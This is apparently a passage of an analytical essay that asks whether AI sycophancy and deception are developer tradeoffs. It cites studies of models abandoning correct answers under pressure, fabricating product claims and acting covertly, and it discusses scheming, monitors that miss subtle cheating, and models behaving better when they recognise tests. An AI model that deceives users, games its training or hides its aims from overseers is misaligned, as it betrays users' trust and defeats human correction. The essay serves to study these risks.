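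The likelihood ratio for practical difficulty can therefore be quite different from the 1.14 in the earlier example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company overrides its testers to please users with probability 0.6 if it habitually puts growth first and 0.2 if it doesn't. The ratio is 3, so someone who was 50% confident that the company puts growth first should be 75% confident after seeing it override its testers.

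It is less clear how much that applies to decisions with much more at stake. As Shlegeris points out, developers don't want an AI takeover either, so they would bear some of the harm in the last column of the table. OpenAI was also stricter about some dangers than about flattery. In April 2025, its tests for misuse by malicious people could block a release. It was more lenient about fabrication and deception, using its tests for them mostly to track progress. After the rollback, OpenAI promised that fabrication, deception and problems with a model's personality could also block a release.

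Practical difficulty also differs from technical difficulty in that laws and agreements can change it directly. The developer in the invented example would stop at different points under different conditions.

| What changes | Flattery when the developer stops |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Research halves the revenue lost at each step | 20% |
| Rivals make the same adjustments, so half of the departing customers have no reason to leave | 20% |
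| A law makes the developer pay for half of the harm to others | 20% |
| The law, together with either of the other two changes | 10% |

Research helps even though the developer already knew how to make every adjustment, because a better method drives away fewer customers. But neither research nor an agreement between rivals is enough by itself to reach the best operating point.

Some theoretical work supports the idea that rivalry matters. In the formal model of *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, safety tends to be higher when one developer has an overwhelming advantage and lower when competitors are evenly matched. Shlegeris similarly expects a reasonable developer to spend more on safety when it has more capability, since further progress is then worth less to it. He thinks the effect is weaker in practice because advances spread quickly between companies.

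Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will reduce the harm, and suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. Such a test was feasible in April 2025, since Anthropic had been running one for three years. It might also have changed the decision about HH by giving testers a measure of sycophancy to weigh against the daily return rate. But companies might train their models to pass the test. For instance, a regulator who tested models only on users who add "right?" would have seen steady progress, even though models still gave in to users who added "maybe?".

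A rule that limited the harm itself, and left companies to find the cheapest way to comply, would avoid some of this. Shlegeris thinks an equivalent rule for the risk of AI takeover is very unlikely. He expects companies to impose a risk of around 10% or 20% a year, and a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than set a limit. Making developers pay for harm works only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the model. Lawyers are already trying to do that for some of ChatGPT's conversations, but it would be much harder for a misleading piece of safety research that no expert can confidently grade.

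## Whether deception follows the same logic

The third objection to the tradeoff argument is that deception may persist for the same reasons as flattery. If so, a company that accepts some flattery because removing it would drive customers away might accept some deception too, including the kind that people worried about AI fear most. Deception also makes failures harder to notice, which weakens the pressure from both markets and liability law to fix them.

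### From giving in to scheming

A model deceives someone when it leads them to believe something that its own information contradicts, and doing so serves some objective, even one as small as getting a good rating. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates lying from fabrication, because a lying model has the right answer and gives a false one to serve some other end.

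In the mildest form of deception, a model agrees with a user although its own reasoning rejects what the user says. In a September study, *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is sure of something false and won't drop it. This user could argue for up to 25 turns, meeting each answer with one of 24 tactics, such as insisting that everybody knows the claim is true. A hundred of the opening questions assumed a false fact, and another hundred assumed a stereotype. A model counted as giving in only if it stated the falsehood as generally true in its own voice. The table shows the results for false facts.

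| Model | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns | Right answer still in its reasoning when it gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | Reasoning not available |

These rates include the 2% to 8% of questions that the models got wrong from the start. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, and held to this until the twelfth turn, when it agreed that the sensors weigh the cars. In its reasoning, it wrote that agreeing would be a lie and planned a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

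Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that models choose to please the user. That may be too strong, because written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer. Also, few real users would argue for 25 turns. But in most of these failures the model had just written the right answer, so ignorance can't explain them.

Overselling is usually worse, because people may build on work that doesn't exist. Lying for an assigned goal, where the model deceives one person on behalf of another, is worse still. In a scenario from *AI-LieDar* (2024), a model plays a property adviser that has to close a sale the same day and might lose it by telling the buyer what an internal inspection found.

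The most serious form of deception is scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims from its developers so that it can pursue them later. Milder forms serve something that training rewarded or a person asked for, whereas a schemer pursues an aim that nobody gave it and deceives the people who could correct it.

### When deceiving pays

The objection says that all of these forms appear under the same two conditions, which are that honesty earns less reward and that detection is uncertain. Deceiving pays when

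gain > chance of getting caught × penalty

Here the penalty is everything the model loses if someone catches it, including the gain itself.

In a hypothetical example, a model that sells bags can make an extra $50 by calling an ordinary bag waterproof. If the buyer finds out, the model loses that $50 and another $150, for a total penalty of $200. Lying pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below 25%. At 10%, the expected loss is only $20, and the penalty would have to exceed $500 to make honesty more profitable. At 1%, it would have to exceed $5,000. A heavier penalty can therefore make up for weaker detection, and vice versa, unless the lie is never caught.

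A model doesn't have to calculate any of this, because training can teach it to deceive in just the situations where deception pays.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the rule in a simulated market. Language models wrote product listings for 30 competing sellers, and the platform saw customers' complaints but never learned which claims were true. Even when the models were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. The platform then lowered a seller's rating after complaints, which reduced that seller's sales.

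The lower rating alone changed almost nothing. The models fabricated less only when a falling rating also triggered a short note to reconsider whatever might have caused the fall. The note didn't mention honesty, and an unrelated note at the same moments had no effect. When the note stayed in place for the rest of the run, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. So a penalty deters only if it acts on whatever changes the model's behaviour. A developer has an advantage because its training algorithm changes the model directly.

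The experiment also shows why detection is the hard part. Buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so on Yang and colleagues' assumptions the penalty had to be about 4.6 times as severe for the most trusted sellers. Buyers also complain about honest sellers by mistake, so the platform had to ignore a low level of complaints to avoid punishing them. Sellers could therefore still profit from a little lying, and the harm from it would nearly quadruple if only 30% of misled buyers complained. The penalty would stop working if misled buyers complained hardly more often than satisfied ones.

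### Models trained to win sales, votes and attention

Yang and colleagues changed the models' circumstances without retraining them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when models are trained to compete. They had two open models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements, and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second training method, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

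The prompts told the models to stay truthful, but nothing in the training checked whether they did, so in the rule's terms the chance of getting caught was zero. The table shows results for the second form of training. Wins are measured in percentage points above an even split in contests against the untrained model. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

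| Task | Model | Extra wins | Deceptive messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, as the rule predicts. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which won more attention and contained less disinformation than before. The study's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but the rate stayed below 5%. On sales, Qwen became more deceptive and gained almost nothing, which puts it at or very near a dominated point. Competing for approval evidently encourages falsehood, but not in fixed proportion to the approval gained.

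Many of the falsehoods were also small. One pitch said a watch case was silicone when the product description didn't give the material, and one post raised a death toll from 78 to 80. There is no evidence that the models were representing the correct information as they wrote, so some of these falsehoods may be fabrication. The commercial benefit seems real, however. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, and people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases.

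### Two readings of the rule

If the rule is right, developers can reduce deception the same way they have reduced fabrication, by giving something up. They can pay for better checking, which raises the chance of catching a lie. They can also give more credit for honestly reporting a failure, which reduces the gain from lying about it.

The SPINE results offer some support. After 25 turns, Claude Sonnet 5 had given in on 21% of the stereotypes and 74% of the false facts, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 20% and 65%. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't similarly train them to hold to a fact under pressure. If that is the reason, developers can train models to hold firm but have done so only where they cared most about the result.

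On the worried reading, the same rule applies to deception. A developer stops making its model more honest when the next improvement would lose it more than it saves, as the developer of the flattering chatbot did. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt describes how this might look. Companies would reduce cheating whenever it got bad enough to make their models less worth using, then stop when the rate was low enough for wide use but still high enough to cause occasional serious incidents.

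Anyone who dismisses sycophancy as "only a tradeoff" would have to say the same about those incidents. The explanation could be true in both cases, but it would show only that the developer could have done better. It leaves open whether what the developer accepted was tolerable. For flattery, that depends on how much harm each case does and how many cases there are. Scheming probably cannot be judged this way, because it may differ from an ordinary tradeoff in several respects.

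### A frontier that nobody can plot

Researchers can plot the tradeoff for mild deception when they know the truth. Huan and colleagues had a small open model play a salesperson, and raised or lowered its honesty by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote. Because they knew the facts about the product, they could plot honesty against success at selling. Some adjustments moved the frontier outward, giving better combinations of the two.

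Nobody knows the true aims of a model that hides them. Suppose the mail company's spam filter also deleted customers' complaints about lost letters. The company would undercount its losses, and it might well choose the threshold that deleted the most complaints. Deception can distort a developer's measurements in the same way, making a model look most honest at the setting where it deceives most successfully.

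Even the figures for ordinary cheating have this problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds, because its monitor may miss some cases. A measured rate of 2% means a true rate of about 2.2% if the monitor catches 90% of cheating, but 20% if it catches only 10%. The developer can estimate how much the monitor misses only from cases found another way, and those may be unusually easy to find.

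Measurement is also getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people catch misbehaving models are weakening.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger sees two ways to get measurements back. One is to build models with a known flaw and see which methods detect it. The other is interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal activity. He argues that a more capable model may be better at acting well in a test, but isn't clearly better at not thinking about the test while it does so. If neither approach works well enough, developers will have to get alignment right without a way to check whether they have succeeded. That is a gap in knowledge, so it counts towards technical difficulty.

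### What selection leaves behind

In Redwood Research's essay on overselling and cheating, Greenblatt argues that two selection pressures together favour models that game their training but show no sign of it afterwards. Training often rewards a model for gaming its tasks, and companies then keep the training methods whose models behave well in actual use. A schemer fits this pattern because it games training to keep its aims from being changed and behaves well elsewhere to avoid suspicion. Greenblatt adds that other kinds of model would also fit, and that some training techniques might reduce the danger.

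An invented example shows how selection can mislead a developer even without any schemers. A model cheats 100 times in a round of training. Eighty of the cheats are obvious ones, which the detector catches 90% of the time, and the other 20 are subtle ones, which it catches 10% of the time. Each round of training removes the share of each kind that the detector catches.

| | Obvious cheats | Subtle cheats | All cheats | Cheats the detector catches |
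|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 100 | 74 |
| After one round | 8 | 18 | 26 | 9 |
| After two rounds | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 | 2.3 |

The developer's figures show a 97% fall in cheating, but the actual fall is 83%, and nearly all the cheating that remains is subtle. The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that training doesn't reward cheating that escapes the detector. If training reinforces that cheating, as Greenblatt fears, it could become more common while the measured rate keeps falling.

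Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Greenblatt, asked why punishing the cheating that people catch wouldn't teach a model to be honest in general. He compared this to parenting, where parents catch only some of their children's misbehaviour and most children still grow up decent. Greenblatt replied that the lesson does carry over to some extent, and that the question is whether it outweighs the effect of rewarding the cheating nobody noticed. He also thinks children are a poor comparison, since they have inborn social instincts and nobody trains them on so many attempts. Patel pointed out that developers also give models far more moral training than any parent could.

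Neither of them has the evidence to settle this. Patel also asked a harder question: how could anyone show that the pessimists are wrong if test results would get better both when models improve and when they get better at hiding? Greenblatt said that improving scores are still evidence of improvement, and that he would worry more if they were getting worse. In early 2025 he had also made a testable prediction, that the rate of bad behaviour would fall while the worst incidents became more serious. He thinks this has roughly happened, apart from a recent rise in the rate that he had not expected.

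### Five places to end up

Greenblatt's essay describes five caricatures of where AI development might be heading.

| Scenario | What the models do | What developers see |
|---|---|---|
| Slopolis | Produce poor work that looks good, where work is hard to check | Signs of trouble, if they are willing to notice them |
| Hackistan | Cheat often and with growing sophistication | Plenty of cheating, mostly after the fact |
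| Schemeria | Pursue hidden long-term aims | Models caught in the act |
| Lurkville | Pursue hidden long-term aims but wait | Nothing wrong |
| Easyland | Behave well, including where nobody checks | Nothing wrong |

He expects reality to be a blend. At the start of 2025 he thought Hackistan might be ahead, but by April 2026 he considered Slopolis more likely, at least around the time AI fully automates AI research. He would worry much more about Schemeria and Lurkville if models could think or store memories in a form people can't read, which he expects to happen before then.

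A tradeoff explanation fits best in Hackistan, where developers can see the failure and decide how much to spend on reducing it. In Slopolis it works only for tasks that somebody can grade. In Lurkville it has nothing to explain, because no failure has come to light, and so Lurkville looks exactly like Easyland. Greenblatt distinguishes the two by asking whether the models are capable of scheming without getting caught. If they clearly aren't, their good behaviour is genuine.

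At present, a more direct reason to doubt that models are scheming is that, as Greenblatt found, they mostly admit to skipped work and cheating as soon as someone asks. A scheming model would have strong reason to deny it.

This is a good reply to the claim that today's overselling is already scheming. It also gives developers a way to detect overselling in seconds, by asking the model. But somebody has to think of the question, and models may not keep answering honestly. Hubinger notes that models already fail to reveal important facts about their goals and knowledge in many situations, and he expects this to get worse. He wants developers to train directly for honest self-reports so that they don't have to rely on luck.

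### Training against covert behaviour

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, made the main attempt to train such behaviour away. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that the researchers could not measure scheming itself, so they counted covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. They tested models in dozens of scenarios and found behaviour consistent with scheming in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

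They then tried a remedy called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written rules before it acts. Crouse (2025), in *AI Might 'Scheme' Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*, reports that they applied it to two OpenAI models. According to *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations*, covert actions became up to 30 times rarer. That is a larger reduction than most remedies for fabrication or flattery have achieved. It supports the hopeful reading, because developers found a behaviour that looks like the beginnings of scheming and trained most of it away.

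However, the models may have recognised the tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes evidence from the same line of research that adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changes how often it acts covertly. It also cites a finding that a newer Claude model was much better than its predecessor at identifying tests when asked afterwards, but mentioned being tested less often at the time. So some of the improvement may reflect better behaviour under observation, but nobody knows how much. Peralice's tests of Claude Fable 5.2 raised the same doubt about cheating.

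Suppose, though, that the whole thirtyfold reduction is real. For flattery, it would remove about 97% of the harm, because the harm adds up case by case. The gravest kinds of deception are different, since a single success might leave people unable to correct the system. To use invented numbers, if a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding at each of 100,000 independent opportunities, the probability of at least one success is about 63%. Cutting the chance per opportunity thirtyfold lowers that probability to about 3%, but if wider use of the model creates 30 times as many opportunities, it goes back to about 63%.

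The rule also works less well when the gain is very large. If the bag seller could make $10,000 from a lie instead of $50, and the extra penalty stayed at $150, lying would pay until the chance of getting caught reached about 98.5%. Developers can raise the penalty for a flattering answer as high as they like, because they set both the reward and the punishment. But they don't control what a schemer stands to gain, and the worst they can do to it is retrain it or shut it down, which they can't do if the scheme succeeds.

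### Which deceptions developers can choose

A tradeoff explanation requires that the developer could have seen the failure and had a remedy available. A model's tendency to give in to stubborn users may well meet both conditions. Developers can detect it on questions with known answers, and they seem to have trained models to resist it on questions about stereotypes. But nobody has measured the downside of doing the same for ordinary facts, where a model that never backed down would frustrate users who were right.

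The tradeoff explanation also applies to lying for an assigned goal, at least where somebody can check the claims. The choice may belong partly to someone other than the developer, such as a shop that tells a model to win sales by any means, but the developer still decides how readily its model will go along with that. The explanation covers overselling when graders could check the work with enough effort, but not when checking it is impossible.

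The tradeoff explanation does not cover scheming while it stays hidden. If a developer caught a model scheming and released the model anyway, the release would be weak evidence of how much remains to be discovered, but about the strongest evidence anyone could have that alignment is difficult in practice.

Real decisions are likely to fall between these two cases. Suppose a developer's tests find almost no deception, but its staff know that the tests miss some and that the model may have recognised them, and a competitor is about to release something better. If the developer goes ahead, it has chosen how much to spend on testing for deception, but it can't have chosen a level of deception because it has no way of knowing what the level is.
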